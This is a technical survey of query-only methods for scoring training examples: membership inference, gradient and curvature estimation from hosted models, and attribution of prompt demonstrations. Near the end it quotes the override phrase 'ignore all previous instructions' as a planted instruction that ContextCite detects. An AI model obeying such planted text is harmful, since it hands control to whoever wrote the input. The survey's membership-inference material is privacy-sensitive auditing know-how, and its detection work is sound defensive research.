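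A user can't recover the checkpoints that VoG needs by querying the final model. Two training runs could take different paths and end with identical weights. The final models would then respond identically to every input, but the same example could have a different VoG score in each run. Older models in a provider's catalogue can't replace the checkpoints, because they usually come from separate training runs. The provider would have to serve checkpoints from the model's own training run.

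A user can try to estimate loss curvature for the final model, but can't average it over training as Garg and colleagues did.

### Do outputs suffice to identify training members?

Sablayrolles and colleagues argue theoretically that a model's outputs are enough for membership inference, which means determining whether a particular example was in the training set. The optimal test they derive uses the weights only to compute the loss on that example, so white-box access would have no advantage.

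Their result depends on an assumption about how random training is. Let $m_i$ be 1 if example $i$ was in the training set and 0 if it wasn't. They assume that training produces the weights $\theta$ with probability

$$\Pr(\theta) \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_i m_i\,L(z_i,\theta)\Big)$$

where the temperature $T$ sets the amount of randomness. Weights with a low total training loss are more likely, and two sets of weights with the same total are equally likely.

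Now compare how probable the observed weights are if example $z_1$ was in the training set and if it wasn't. With the other training examples held fixed, they contribute the same factors in both cases, so these cancel:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\theta \mid z_1 \text{ in})}{\Pr(\theta \mid z_1 \text{ out})} = \frac{\tau(z_1) - L(z_1,\theta)}{T}$$

Here $\tau(z_1)$ is a kind of average loss on $z_1$ among models that didn't train on it, weighted towards the lower losses. Suppose $T = 1$ and $z_1$ had a 50% chance of being in the training set. If $\tau(z_1)$ is 1.1 and the model's loss on $z_1$ is 0.1, the probability of membership rises to 73%. If $\tau(z_1)$ is also 0.1, the probability stays at 50%, because the example is easy enough that models that didn't train on it do just as well.

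The full test averages the probability of membership over the unknown training status of the other examples, and nobody can compute $\tau$ exactly. Sablayrolles and colleagues approximate it, in the simplest case by using the same threshold for every example. So even in this theory, the user needs some idea of how other models would do on the same example, in addition to one model's outputs.

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) argue in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that the assumption fails for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains on small random batches. The assumed distribution fits a procedure in which the learning rate shrinks towards zero and the training algorithm adds carefully scaled random noise. Ordinary SGD takes steps of a finite size, and its noise comes from the choice of batches. They show, under assumptions of their own, that with SGD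 the probability of the final weights depends on the gradient and the Hessian as well as the training loss.

Leaving out weight decay, their score for membership is

$$\frac{L(z_1)}{1+\mu} - \frac{1}{\eta}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\|u\|^2 + 2\,u_0\cdot u\Big)$$

where $u = H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_1)$ and $u_0 = H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L_0$. The vector $u$ is Koh and Liang's influence of $z_1$ on the weights with its sign reversed, $L_0$ is the loss of the other training examples divided by $n$, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ is the momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next.

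If training with $z_1$ reached an exact minimum, the gradient of $z_1$ balances the gradients of the other examples, so $u_0 = -u/n$. The bracket then equals $-\|u\|^2/n$, which raises the score. If training without $z_1$ reached an exact minimum, $u_0$ is zero and the bracket equals $+\|u\|^2/n$, which lowers the score. The score therefore tests whether the gradients of the other training examples oppose the gradient of $z_1$, so computing it requires knowing those examples.

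Suri and colleagues tested the score on small models, because computing the Hessian of a large one takes too much compute. For each dataset, they trained 128 models, each on a random half of the data. The table compares the AUROC of their method and two black-box methods: the loss alone, and LiRA, which compares the target model's loss with the losses of the 127 other models.

| Dataset | Loss alone | LiRA | Suri and colleagues' score |
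|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 (shopping records) | 0.531 | 0.644 | 0.703 |
| MNIST, odd or even digits | 0.500 | 0.568 | 0.542 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.507 | 0.578 | 0.594 |

The white-box score is clearly better on the shopping records, slightly better on Fashion-MNIST and worse on the digits. It also relies on knowing every other training example, and Suri and colleagues report that it does much worse without that knowledge.

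To check whether this knowledge explains the advantage, they gave it to two black-box methods on a smaller version of the shopping data. Those methods reached 0.737 and 0.633, compared with 0.791 for the white-box score. But ordinary LiRA reached 0.767 without the extra knowledge. The best possible test that uses this knowledge would do at least as well as LiRA, so neither method was close to the best. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the weights.

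The size of an example's influence was only weakly predictive by itself. On the same smaller dataset, the term with $\|u\|^2$ had an AUROC of 0.591, while the term that compares $u$ with the other examples had 0.704. On the full shopping data, an earlier white-box method that uses only an example's self-influence did no better than the loss, at 0.531.

Suri and colleagues are probably right that the assumption behind the black-box result doesn't describe ordinary training. But their theorem assumes that the loss on each example is close to the average, and that removing one example leaves the Hessian and the minimum loss unchanged. They expect the second assumption to hold when the example isn't an outlier. Mislabelled and memorised examples are often outliers, so the theorem is least reliable for the examples an auditor most wants to find.

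Their score also uses the learning rate, the momentum and the rest of the training set, which the user of a closed model rarely knows. For such a user, the practical way to test whether an example was in the training set is still to compare the model's loss on it with a threshold set for that example using other models trained on similar data.

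## How are gradient scores estimated from queries alone?

A user who can see a hosted classifier's output probabilities can estimate the slope of the loss by altering an input slightly and measuring how much the loss changes. Such estimates are called zeroth-order because they use only a function's values, not its derivatives. Estimating a whole saliency map this way takes thousands of queries per image, but ranking requires only one number per example, and about a hundred queries give a usable estimate of the gradient's norm.

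### One feature at a time

The simplest method changes one feature and leaves the others alone:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h\,e_i) - L(x)}{h}$$

Here $h$ is a small step and $e_i$ is a vector with 1 at feature $i$ and 0 everywhere else. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 features, so estimating its input gradient takes 3,073 queries, one for the unaltered image and one for each altered feature. For 50,000 such images, that comes to about 154 million queries, whereas someone with the weights would need 50,000 backward passes.

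The estimate depends heavily on the step size. In the logistic model with weights (1, 2), the true derivative of the loss with respect to the first feature is −0.38 at example B = (0.5, 0). If the interface rounds probabilities to three decimal places, a step of 0.001 gives an estimate of −1.61, because the probability rises from 0.6225 to 0.6227 but the interface reports a rise from 0.622 to 0.623. With a step of 2, rounding hardly matters, but the loss flattens out over that distance and the estimate is −0.20. A step of 0.1 gives −0.38.

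If each reported loss is off by at most $\delta$, the error of the estimate is at most roughly

$$\frac{h}{2}\left|\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i^2}\right| + \frac{2\delta}{h}$$

The first term is the bias from the curvature of the loss, which grows with the step size $h$. The second is the rounding error, which grows as the step shrinks. The total error is smallest when $h = 2\sqrt{\delta/|\partial^2 L/\partial x_i^2|}$, which is about 0.12 for B. Because the best step depends on the curvature around each example, a single step for the whole dataset generally won't be best for every example.

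Random variation in the scores has the same effect as rounding. If the reported loss varies from query to query with a standard deviation of $s$, the estimated slope has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s/h$. Halving the step $h$ doubles the slope's standard deviation, and returning it to its previous value requires averaging over four times as many repeated queries.

Some providers may add such variation on purpose, because attackers use the same estimates to find small changes that fool a classifier. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) propose a defence that multiplies the logits by a random factor, which changes the probabilities but never the top label. This would distort an auditor's estimates as much as an attacker's. If the factor varied B's logit between 0.45 and 0.55, the loss would change by up to about 0.019. Dividing by a step of 0.001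 would turn that into an error of up to about 19 from one query alone.

### Random directions give a poor map

Instead of changing one feature at a time, one can change all of them at once in a random direction $u$. The change in the loss then estimates the directional derivative, which is the dot product of the gradient $g$ with $u$. Multiplying this number by $u$ and averaging over $n$ directions gives an estimate of the whole gradient:

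$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{L(x + h u_j) - L(x)}{h}\,u_j$$

If the entries of each $u_j$ are independent standard normal draws, the average of $u_j u_j^T$ is the identity matrix. The average of $(g \cdot u_j)\,u_j$ is therefore $g$, so the method is right on average when the step is small.

*Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (Dhurandhar, Pedapati et al., 2019) uses a version of this estimator to find which changes to a loan application would reverse a model's decision. Its directions have length 1, so it multiplies the result by the number of features $d$. The printed formula also divides by the step size twice, presumably by mistake. If the step size were the same for the whole dataset, the extra division wouldn't affect a ranking, but the values would be wrong.

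How close is $\hat g$ to the true gradient? Suppose the loss is linear over the distance of the step, and rotate the axes so that $g$ points along the first one. Let $a_j$ be the first entry of $u_j$ and $b_{jk}$ its $k$-th entry. Then

$$\frac{\hat g_1}{\|g\|} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j a_j^2 \approx 1, \qquad \frac{\hat g_k}{\|g\|} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j a_j b_{jk} \quad (k \ge 2)$$

Each of the other $d-1$ entries should be zero, but in fact has a variance of $1/n$. Their squares add up to about $(d-1)/n$, so the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about

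$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (d-1)/n}} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d-1}}$$

With 100 directions and 3,072 features, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is $\sqrt{100/3171} \approx 0.18$, and the errors in the map are more than five times as large as the gradient. A cosine of 0.5 takes about 1,000 directions. A cosine of 0.9 takes about 13,000, and changing the features one at a time would take fewer queries than that.

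The 100 measurements measure the gradient only within a 100-dimensional subspace of a 3,072-dimensional space. A random subspace of that size contains on average about 3% of the gradient's squared length, so a better way of combining the same measurements wouldn't help much.

### A norm takes far fewer queries

The directional derivatives themselves are much more useful for ranking. Since $g \cdot u_j$ is a weighted sum of independent normal variables, it is normal too, with a mean of 0 and a variance of $\|g\|^2$. Its square therefore has an average of $\|g\|^2$, which suggests the estimate

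$$\widehat{\|g\|^2} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\frac{L(x + h u_j) - L(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

The square of a normal variable with variance $\|g\|^2$ has a variance of $2\|g\|^4$, so the average of $n$ of them has a variance of $2\|g\|^4/n$. Dividing its square root by $\|g\|^2$ gives

$$\text{relative standard deviation} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With 100 directions this is about 14% for the squared norm, or 7% for the norm. The formula doesn't depend on the number of features, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 150,528 features, takes 101 queries, the same as a small image. For 50,000 images the total is about 5 million queries, compared with 154 million for maps of the smaller images.

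Whether a 14% error is acceptable depends on how close the scores are. If one image's squared norm is twice another's, their estimates will be in the wrong order less than once in a thousand times. If one is only 10% larger, the order will be wrong about a third of the time, and reducing that rate to one in twenty takes about 1,200 directions. An auditor could rank the whole dataset with 100 directions and then use more queries on the images near the top.

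Noise does more harm here than in a map, because squaring makes every error positive. Independent errors with a standard deviation of $s$ add an average of $2s^2/h^2$ to the estimated squared norm. In the logistic model, the loss gradients of A and B have squared norms of 0.0016 and 0.71. If $s$ is 0.0001 and $h$ is 0.001, noise adds about 0.02 to both, which barely changes B's score but makes up more than nine tenths of A's. One can estimate $s$ by repeating an unaltered query and then subtract the average effect of the noise, but this won't restore the order of the many examples whose gradients are small.

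Curvature also adds error, making a sharply curved loss look steep. Querying $x + hu_j$ and $x - hu_j$ and dividing the difference between the results by $2h$ cancels most of this error but takes about twice as many queries. In ordinary image files, however, a black pixel can't be made darker or a white one lighter, so on images with plain black or white backgrounds many of the changes could go in only one direction.

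Estimating gradients from queries assumes that the output changes smoothly with the input. Dhurandhar and colleagues also want to explain random forests and boosted trees, whose outputs change in jumps. Their estimator measures the slope of a smoothed function, the average of the model's output over a small ball around the input. Trees have such a slope, but the slope's size depends heavily on the ball's radius. Text interfaces don't allow small changes to the input.

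Even a perfect estimate of the gradient norm may not be worth 101 queries if it ranks the examples the same way as the loss, which takes only one query. This happens in the logistic model, so it makes sense to compare the two rankings on a few hundred examples before scoring a whole dataset.

### The likelihood-ratio estimator

There is also an estimator that doesn't compare two outputs at all. It adds normal noise $z$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature, multiplies each output by the noise that produced it, and averages:

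$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(x + z_j)\,z_j$$

Here $f$ can be the loss or the probability of a class. To see why this gives a gradient, write $\pi(z)$ for the density of the noise. For a normal distribution, $\nabla\pi(z) = -z\,\pi(z)/\sigma^2$, so integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f(x+z)\,z}{\sigma^2}\right] = -\int f(x+z)\,\nabla\pi(z)\,dz = \int \nabla f(x+z)\,\pi(z)\,dz = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+z)\big]$$

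The result is the average gradient over noisy copies of the input. As $\sigma$ shrinks, it approaches the gradient at $x$, but the estimate becomes more variable. Suppose a model gives an image's class a probability of 0.9, and we use 100 copies with $\sigma = 0.1$. Even if every copy got that same probability, each entry of the estimate would have a standard deviation of $0.9/(0.1 \times \sqrt{100}) = 0.9$. If the true gradient has a norm of 1 spread over 3,072 features, a typical entry is only 0.02. Subtracting $f(x)$ from every output removes this variation and turns the formula into the random-direction estimator. It takes one extra query.

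### GEEX: adding a path

Cai and Wunder (2024), in *On Gradient-Like Explanation under a Black-Box Setting*, use the likelihood-ratio estimator to build GEEX, a query-only counterpart of integrated gradients. They argue that even an accurate estimate of the gradient is a bad explanation, because it saturates just as the exact gradient does. It therefore violates the sensitivity axiom, under which a feature must get a nonzero score if changing it changes the output. Their counterexample is the sigmoid function of a single feature, whose slope at $x = 10$ is about 0.00005, and more queries only bring the estimate closer to that value.

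Like integrated gradients, GEEX follows the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. For each query it picks a random position $\alpha_j$ between 0 and 1, adds noise $\epsilon_j$ and records the output. With normal noise, the attributions are

$$\xi = \frac{x - x'}{n} \odot \sum_{j=1}^{n} f\big(x' + \alpha_j(x - x') + \epsilon_j\big)\,\frac{\epsilon_j}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Estimating a separate gradient at each of 50 points would leave only a fiftieth of the queries for each. GEEX gives every query its own point on the path, so nearby queries support one another. It also uses noise in pairs, $\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$, which cancels the constant part of the output just as subtracting $f(x)$ does.

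GEEX satisfies sensitivity and completeness only in the limit of many queries. The gap between the sum of its attributions and $f(x) - f(x')$ therefore roughly indicates how noisy the map is, although errors at different pixels can cancel.

Cai and Wunder tested GEEX with 5,000 queries per image. They removed pixels from highest to lowest attribution and measured the average share of the model's confidence lost during the removal. A higher number means the map ranked influential pixels near the top. In the table, removing a pixel means replacing it with its baseline value, which is black for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a blurred copy of the image for ImageNet. SmoothGrad averages exact gradients over noisy copies of the image.

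| Source of the pixel order | Access | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEEX | Queries | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.795 |
| Integrated gradients | White-box | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.881 |
| SmoothGrad | White-box | 0.884 | 0.840 | 0.378 |
| Estimated gradient alone | Queries | 0.883 | 0.838 | 0.381 |
| Random order | None | 0.309 | 0.357 | 0.400 |

On the two sets of small images, GEEX matches or slightly outperforms integrated gradients. On ImageNet it is clearly worse, though it still beats the other query-only methods tested and gets closer to integrated gradients with more queries. The number of features may explain the difference. By the cosine formula, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients after 5,000 queries is roughly 0.9 for an MNIST image, which has 784 features, but only about 0.1 for an ImageNet picture, which has 268,203. Cai and Wunder reduce the problem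 by blurring the noise so that neighbouring pixels change together, which effectively lowers the number of features.

On ImageNet, both the estimated gradient and SmoothGrad did worse than removing pixels at random. Cai and Wunder attribute this to saturation, and the table supports this explanation, since SmoothGrad has no estimation noise and did just as badly. But when they replaced the removed pixels with random values instead, SmoothGrad reached 0.856, compared with 0.743 for random order and 0.729 for the estimated gradient. Estimation noise therefore also seems to be a serious problem.

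GEEX is hard to recommend for ranking examples. It would take 250 million queries for 50,000 images, and there is little evidence that even exact integrated gradients rank examples well.

### Noise in one block at a time

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, try to make the likelihood-ratio estimator more accurate by adding noise to only part of the image. Each query picks a random rectangle and leaves everything outside it unchanged. If $J_j$ is a mask with 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside, and every pixel has a probability $q$ of being inside, the estimator is

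$$\hat g = \frac{1}{nq\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(x + J_j \odot z_j)\,(J_j \odot z_j)$$

When every pixel changes at once, it is hard to separate one pixel's effect from the combined effect of the others. Changing only a small block of pixels at a time reduces this interference.

On ImageNet pictures with noise added across the whole image, the measured cosine between the estimated gradient and the one from backpropagation was 0.03 for 100 noisy copies, 0.08 for 1,000, 0.11 for 10,000 and 0.21 for 100,000. For 150,528 features, the formula above gives 0.03, 0.08, 0.25 and 0.63. The measured values match the formula very well up to 1,000 copies, then fall well below it. This is likely because the noise was too wide, so extra queries brought the estimate closer to the average gradient over noisy copies instead of the gradient at the image itself.

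Blocks a tenth the size of the image raised the cosine to 0.385, and blocks half its size gave 0.148. However, Zhang and colleagues prove that blocks reduce the variance only if each pixel receives noise as many times as it would without blocks, which takes ten times as many queries when a block covers a tenth of the image. For a linear function with $f(x)$ subtracted, blocks therefore make almost no difference for a fixed number of queries. Blocks may still help in practice because a partly noisy image stays closer to the original, which reduces the bias.

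Zhang and colleagues also compared the maps with white-box maps, which use exact gradients, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and four networks. They removed pixels in order of importance, which should lower the model's confidence quickly, and added them to a blank image in the same order, which should raise it quickly. The maps from estimated gradients scored better in every comparison, for plain gradients, integrated gradients and two other methods. For example, with integrated gradients on ResNet-18, estimated gradients had a removal score of 10.3, compared with 11.9 for exact gradients (lower is better), and an insertion score of 64.8, compared with 62.2 (higher is better).

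Surprisingly, such inaccurate gradients make better maps than exact ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the added noise smooths out irregularities in the gradient, which is plausible, since SmoothGrad works on the same principle. But a good result on a removal test doesn't show that the estimated gradient is close to the true one. The test also uses only the order of the pixels within one image, so it can't show whether gradient sizes are comparable between images, as they must be for ranking examples.

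For models that return only a label, they replace the loss with the distance between the predicted and correct labels in WordNet, a network of related words. For models that return only text, they use an open model's embeddings to measure how similar the answer is to the correct one. They apply the second method to GPT-Vision and show some plausible maps, but they have no exact gradients of that model to check the maps against.

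### Curvature from four losses

*Curvature Clues* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and Roy, 2024) reports the most direct test of zeroth-order scores on individual examples. It estimates loss curvature from queries and uses it for membership inference, since curvature tends to be lower on training images than on new ones.

In each round, they draw two random vectors $u$ and $v$ with entries of +1 or −1 and query four points around the image:

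$$D = \frac{L(x+hv+hu) - L(x-hv+hu) - L(x+hv-hu) + L(x-hv-hu)}{4h^2} \approx u^T H v$$

where $H$ is the input Hessian. Multiplying $D$ by $u \cdot v$ gives a number whose average is $\mathrm{tr}(H)$. (The printed formula also multiplies by the square of the number of features, which changes every score by the same factor.) They use ten rounds and a step of 0.001, so each image takes 40 loss values, or 80 when they also score its mirror image. Scoring 50,000 images once takes 2 million queries.

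This estimator is noisier than it needs to be. If the loss is quadratic around the image, the variance of one round works out to be at least about twice $\mathrm{tr}(H)^2$, so after ten rounds the standard deviation is still at least 45% of the trace. Using the same vector twice would be much better:

$$\frac{L(x+hv) - 2L(x) + L(x-hv)}{h^2} \approx v^T H v$$

This version also averages $\mathrm{tr}(H)$. Ten rounds take 21 queries instead of 40, and for an image with 3,072 features the standard deviation is at least 39 times smaller. The original version may still work for membership inference because its noise is proportional to the size of $H$, which is small around training images.

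The four losses can also provide $\mathrm{tr}(H^2)$, the score that Garg and colleagues used to find memorised examples. It is the average of $D^2$, without multiplying by $u \cdot v$. As with the gradient's norm, the relative error doesn't grow with the number of features. With 100 rounds of normally distributed vectors, the error is between 14% and 28%, depending on how evenly the curvature is spread over directions.

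Rounding affects curvature estimates more than slope estimates, because the difference is divided by $h^2$ rather than $h$. With a step of 0.001, an error of one millionth in each loss can change a slope by 0.002 but $D$ by 1. An interface that returns only a few decimal places would need a much larger step.

### How well does it identify training images?

To decide whether an image was in the training set, Ravikumar and colleagues compare its curvature in the target model with its curvature in similar networks, called shadow models. They trained 64 shadow models for each CIFAR dataset, each on a random half of the images, and used 52 of Feldman and Zhang's networks for ImageNet. For each image, they fit one normal distribution to its curvature in the models that trained on it and another to its curvature in the models that didn't. They then check which distribution better fits its curvature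 in the target model.

The test has two versions, one using the ratio of the two probabilities and the other using the difference of their logarithms. The table compares both with earlier methods by AUROC. The method of Ye and colleagues compares an example's loss with its losses under models that didn't train on it. The method of Sablayrolles and colleagues uses a separate loss threshold for each example.

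| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature, log version | 0.775 | 0.935 | 0.688 |
| Curvature, ratio version | 0.723 | 0.902 | 0.589 |
| Ye and colleagues | 0.758 | 0.909 | 0.673 |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 0.765 | 0.811 | 0.615 |
| LiRA | 0.735 | 0.889 | 0.617 |
| One loss threshold for all images | 0.632 | 0.821 | 0.604 |

The log version has the highest AUROC on all three datasets, but its lead over the best earlier method is only 0.01 to 0.03. On CIFAR-10 the lead is 0.015, and each method's result varied by about 0.013 across three repetitions. The ratio version does worse on CIFAR-10 than a single loss threshold, which needs only one query per image and no shadow models.

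The two versions' AUROCs differ by 0.10 on CIFAR-10, although the printed formulas imply they should be the same. The log version is the negative logarithm of the ratio, so both should rank the images identically, apart from direction. The experiments must have computed something that the formulas leave out, so anyone using the method should start from the released code.

The order of the two versions reverses when false positives must be very rare, putting the ratio version ahead. On CIFAR-100, with thresholds that wrongly flag only 0.1% of the images outside the training set, the ratio version finds 23.9% of the training images, LiRA finds 15.8% and the log version finds 8.3%. At 0.01%, they find 17.2%, 6.6% and 0.1%. LiRA would probably do better with more shadow models, since its developers used 256.

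Ravikumar and colleagues also measured how much AUROC improves with access to the weights. A white-box estimate of curvature raises the log version's AUROC from 0.935 to 0.950 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.688 to 0.742 on CIFAR-10, and the ratio version's from 0.589 to 0.685 on CIFAR-10. Access may not explain the whole gap, because the white-box estimate follows Garg and colleagues, whose score measures $\mathrm{tr}(H^2)$ instead of $\mathrm{tr}(H)$. A less noisy query-only estimator might close part of the rest.

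### Two upper bounds

*Curvature Clues* also offers a theoretical argument that curvature beats the model's probabilities once the training set is large enough. It measures how well a score could separate training examples from others by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If training is $\epsilon$-differentially private, the divergence for the model's probabilities is at most $\epsilon$. For curvature, the bound is

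$$\frac{\big[\ell_{\max}\,m\,(1-e^{-\epsilon}) + c\big]^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $m$ is the number of training examples, $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the curvature scores and $c$ collects several other constants. This grows with $m$, so for a large enough dataset it exceeds $\epsilon$.

But these are both upper bounds, and a higher upper bound doesn't mean a higher value, so a score with a high bound could still separate nothing. Ravikumar and colleagues address this by assuming that both bounds are tight, meaning the true values equal them.

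That assumption can't hold in the case they need. Differential privacy limits everything computed from a trained model, including curvature, so the divergence of curvature is also at most $\epsilon$, however large the dataset. The curvature bound therefore can't be tight where it exceeds $\epsilon$.

So the case for curvature depends on the experiments. On random subsets of CIFAR-100, the log version beat earlier methods with more than about 5,000 training images, and the ratio version did so at 15,000 to 20,000. This fits the prediction that curvature gains an advantage as the dataset grows, but the result comes from one dataset, and Ravikumar and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain the log version.

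### What the shadow models require

Shadow models don't need the same architecture as the target. With ResNet-18 shadow models, the log version had an AUROC of 0.737 against a VGG11 network (LiRA had 0.629) and 0.878 against an Inception network (LiRA had 0.838). It reached only 0.581 against a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Of the three targets, the vision transformer is the closest to a typical hosted model, which has usually been pretrained on a lot of other data.

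The data requirement is harder to meet, because the shadow models in these experiments trained on random halves of the dataset that the target model's training images came from. Someone testing a commercial model rarely knows what its training data looked like, and shadow models trained on different data could misestimate an image's normal curvature. Training 64 shadow models is manageable for CIFAR-10 but not for a large language model.

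An auditor who fine-tuned a hosted model on their own dataset already knows which examples it trained on, so the useful part of *Curvature Clues* for them is the query-only curvature score, which they could use to rank those examples without any shadow models. The paper's membership results show that this score contains information about individual images. To test whether it also puts wrong labels near the top, the auditor could deliberately change a few hundred labels before fine-tuning and see where those examples rank.

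## What can replace the gradient of a hosted model?

A user who can't get gradients from a hosted model can delete parts of its input and measure how the output changes, or compute scores on an open model and apply them to the hosted one. Some newer methods score examples without backpropagation, but most need the model's hidden states or weights, so they don't work through an ordinary interface.

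Deleting parts of the input works best with demonstrations, which are worked examples placed in a prompt to show a language model the task, such as a film review followed by its label. The model learns from these examples without any change to its weights. Because they are also part of the input, a saliency method can score them directly.

### Adding up saliency over a demonstration

Someone with access to the weights can compute a saliency score for each prompt token and add up the scores within each demonstration. For integrated gradients, completeness fixes only the total of these sums, so an auditor could learn something from each sum that they couldn't learn from the output.

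*DETAIL* (2024), which proposes another way to score demonstrations, found that integrated gradients did no better than chance at choosing which ones to remove from a prompt. Each prompt held 20 demonstrations. The study scored them on 20 validation questions, removed ten based on the scores, and measured the model's accuracy on 120 other questions. Averaged over four text-classification tasks, accuracy was 47.7% with integrated gradients and 49.0% with random removal. Integrated gradients also took 8 to 20 minutes per prompt.

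*DETAIL* suggests that methods designed for tokens generalise poorly to whole demonstrations. This fits the proof by Ancona and colleagues that the attributions of a group of features needn't add up to the effect of removing the group. But the test was hard, because the study replaced the labels with arbitrary letters and the model had to learn their meaning from the prompt. On the two film-review tasks, accuracy after random removal was below 50%, no better than guessing between two labels. Saliency might do better on a task that the model has learned.

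Saliency can also depend on a demonstration's position. In *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied the attention weights of LLaMA-7B, which control how much the model draws on one token when it processes another. They multiplied each weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it, and compared the resulting saliency scores at each demonstration's answer. Saliency rose from the first demonstration to the last when the task was to name a country's capital, but showed no such trend when the task was to label strings of letters as short or long. In the capitals task, a ranking by saliency could therefore favour the demonstrations that came last in the prompt. Shuffling the demonstrations several times and averaging each one's scores would reduce this effect.

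Saliency scores may also depend on the length of the prompt. In *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, prompts with eight demonstrations. Adding written reasoning to the demonstrations lowered the saliency of the important words in the question on all four datasets. They suggest that a longer prompt spreads the scores over more tokens. If so, raw saliency values aren't comparable between prompts of different lengths. They also found that different gradient methods gave significantly different values.

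### Removing one demonstration at a time

A user who sees only outputs can delete a demonstration and measure how much the log-probability of the answer falls. For a prompt with 20 demonstrations this takes 21 queries, one for the full prompt and one for each deletion.

This method fails when demonstrations are redundant. Suppose a prompt has three demonstrations. A and B teach the same rule, and C is irrelevant. The model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 if the prompt contains A, B or both, and 0.5 if it contains neither. Deleting only A or only B changes nothing because the other is still there. All three demonstrations therefore get a score of 0, although deleting A and B together lowers the log-probability by 0.59.

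Deleting random subsets of the demonstrations solves this problem. The logit of the probability, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, is easier to work with, and is 2.2 for a probability of 0.9 and 0 for 0.5. If A, B and C are each included in a random half of the prompts, the logit averages 2.2 over the prompts with A. It averages 1.1 over the prompts without A, because half of those contain B. A linear model fitted to these results gives A and B each a weight of 2.2 − 1.1 = 1.1, and gives C a weight of 0.

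Shapley values give the same answer here. A demonstration's Shapley value is its average effect over all the orders in which the demonstrations could be added. A raises the logit by 2.2 when added before B and by 0 when added after B, so its value is 1.1.

With more copies, the two methods diverge. If $k$ demonstrations all teach the same rule and any one of them is enough, then

$$\text{fitted weight} = \frac{2.2}{2^{k-1}}, \qquad \text{Shapley value} = \frac{2.2}{k}$$

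The fitted weight shrinks quickly because a demonstration makes a difference only if all the other copies are missing, which rarely happens when each one has a 50% chance of being included. With ten copies, the fitted weight is 0.004 and the Shapley value is 0.22. Using smaller subsets raises the fitted weight, to 0.85 if each demonstration has only a 10% chance of being included, but the scores then describe very short prompts instead of the one the user cares about.

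Redundancy may explain some poor results in *DETAIL*. In one test, *DETAIL* mislabels 4 of the 20 demonstrations in each prompt, and deleting one demonstration at a time finds them about as well as picking at random. In another test, which removes ten demonstrations, choosing them with a linear model fitted to random subsets gives an average accuracy of 49.8%, compared with 49.0% for choosing them at random.

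### How many subsets does it take?

Exact Shapley values for 20 demonstrations require the model's output on every subset, which takes about a million queries. Estimating them by averaging over random orders takes about 20 queries per order. Fitting a linear model can take far fewer queries if most of its weights are zero.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use this to find which parts of a prompt led a model to write a particular statement. They divide the context into sources, usually sentences, and proceed as follows:

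1. Draw random subsets of the sources, including each source with a probability of one half.
2. Run the model on each subset and record the probability $f(v)$ of the original response. The vector $v$ has a 1 for each source in the subset and a 0 for each source left out.
3. Convert the probabilities to logits, which suit a linear model better because they have no upper or lower limit.
4. Fit the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the sum of their absolute values.

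With $n$ subsets, the last step minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\log\frac{f(v_j)}{1-f(v_j)} - b - w\cdot v_j\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

and the weight $w_i$ is the score of source $i$. The penalty sets most of the weights to zero. Ordinary regression would need at least 99 subsets to determine the weights of 98 sentences and the constant $b$. In one example, a response about the weather in Antarctica, *ContextCite* used 32 subsets for 98 sentences and found that two of the sentences were mainly responsible.

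LIME, an older and better-known method, also fits a linear model to the outputs for altered inputs, but gives more weight to inputs closer to the original. *DETAIL* tested it on tokens and added up the scores within each demonstration, as it did for integrated gradients. Accuracy was 48.6%, slightly below the accuracy with random removal.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested their method on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With only 32 subsets, it consistently matched or beat deleting one source at a time, attention weights, text similarity and the norm of the input gradient at each source's tokens. Deleting one source at a time is by definition the best way to find the single source whose removal lowers the probability most, so its weakness is with groups of sources. The method also ranked planted instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions",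 first more than 95% of the time.

These tests suit LASSO because only a few sentences usually matter to a given statement. In a prompt made of demonstrations, many can matter at once. In the string-length task of Zheng and colleagues, LLaMA-7B needed more than seven demonstrations to exceed 80% accuracy, and the information came from all of them. LASSO's penalty sets most of the weights to zero, which would suit such a prompt poorly, so ranking the demonstrations would probably take more subsets.

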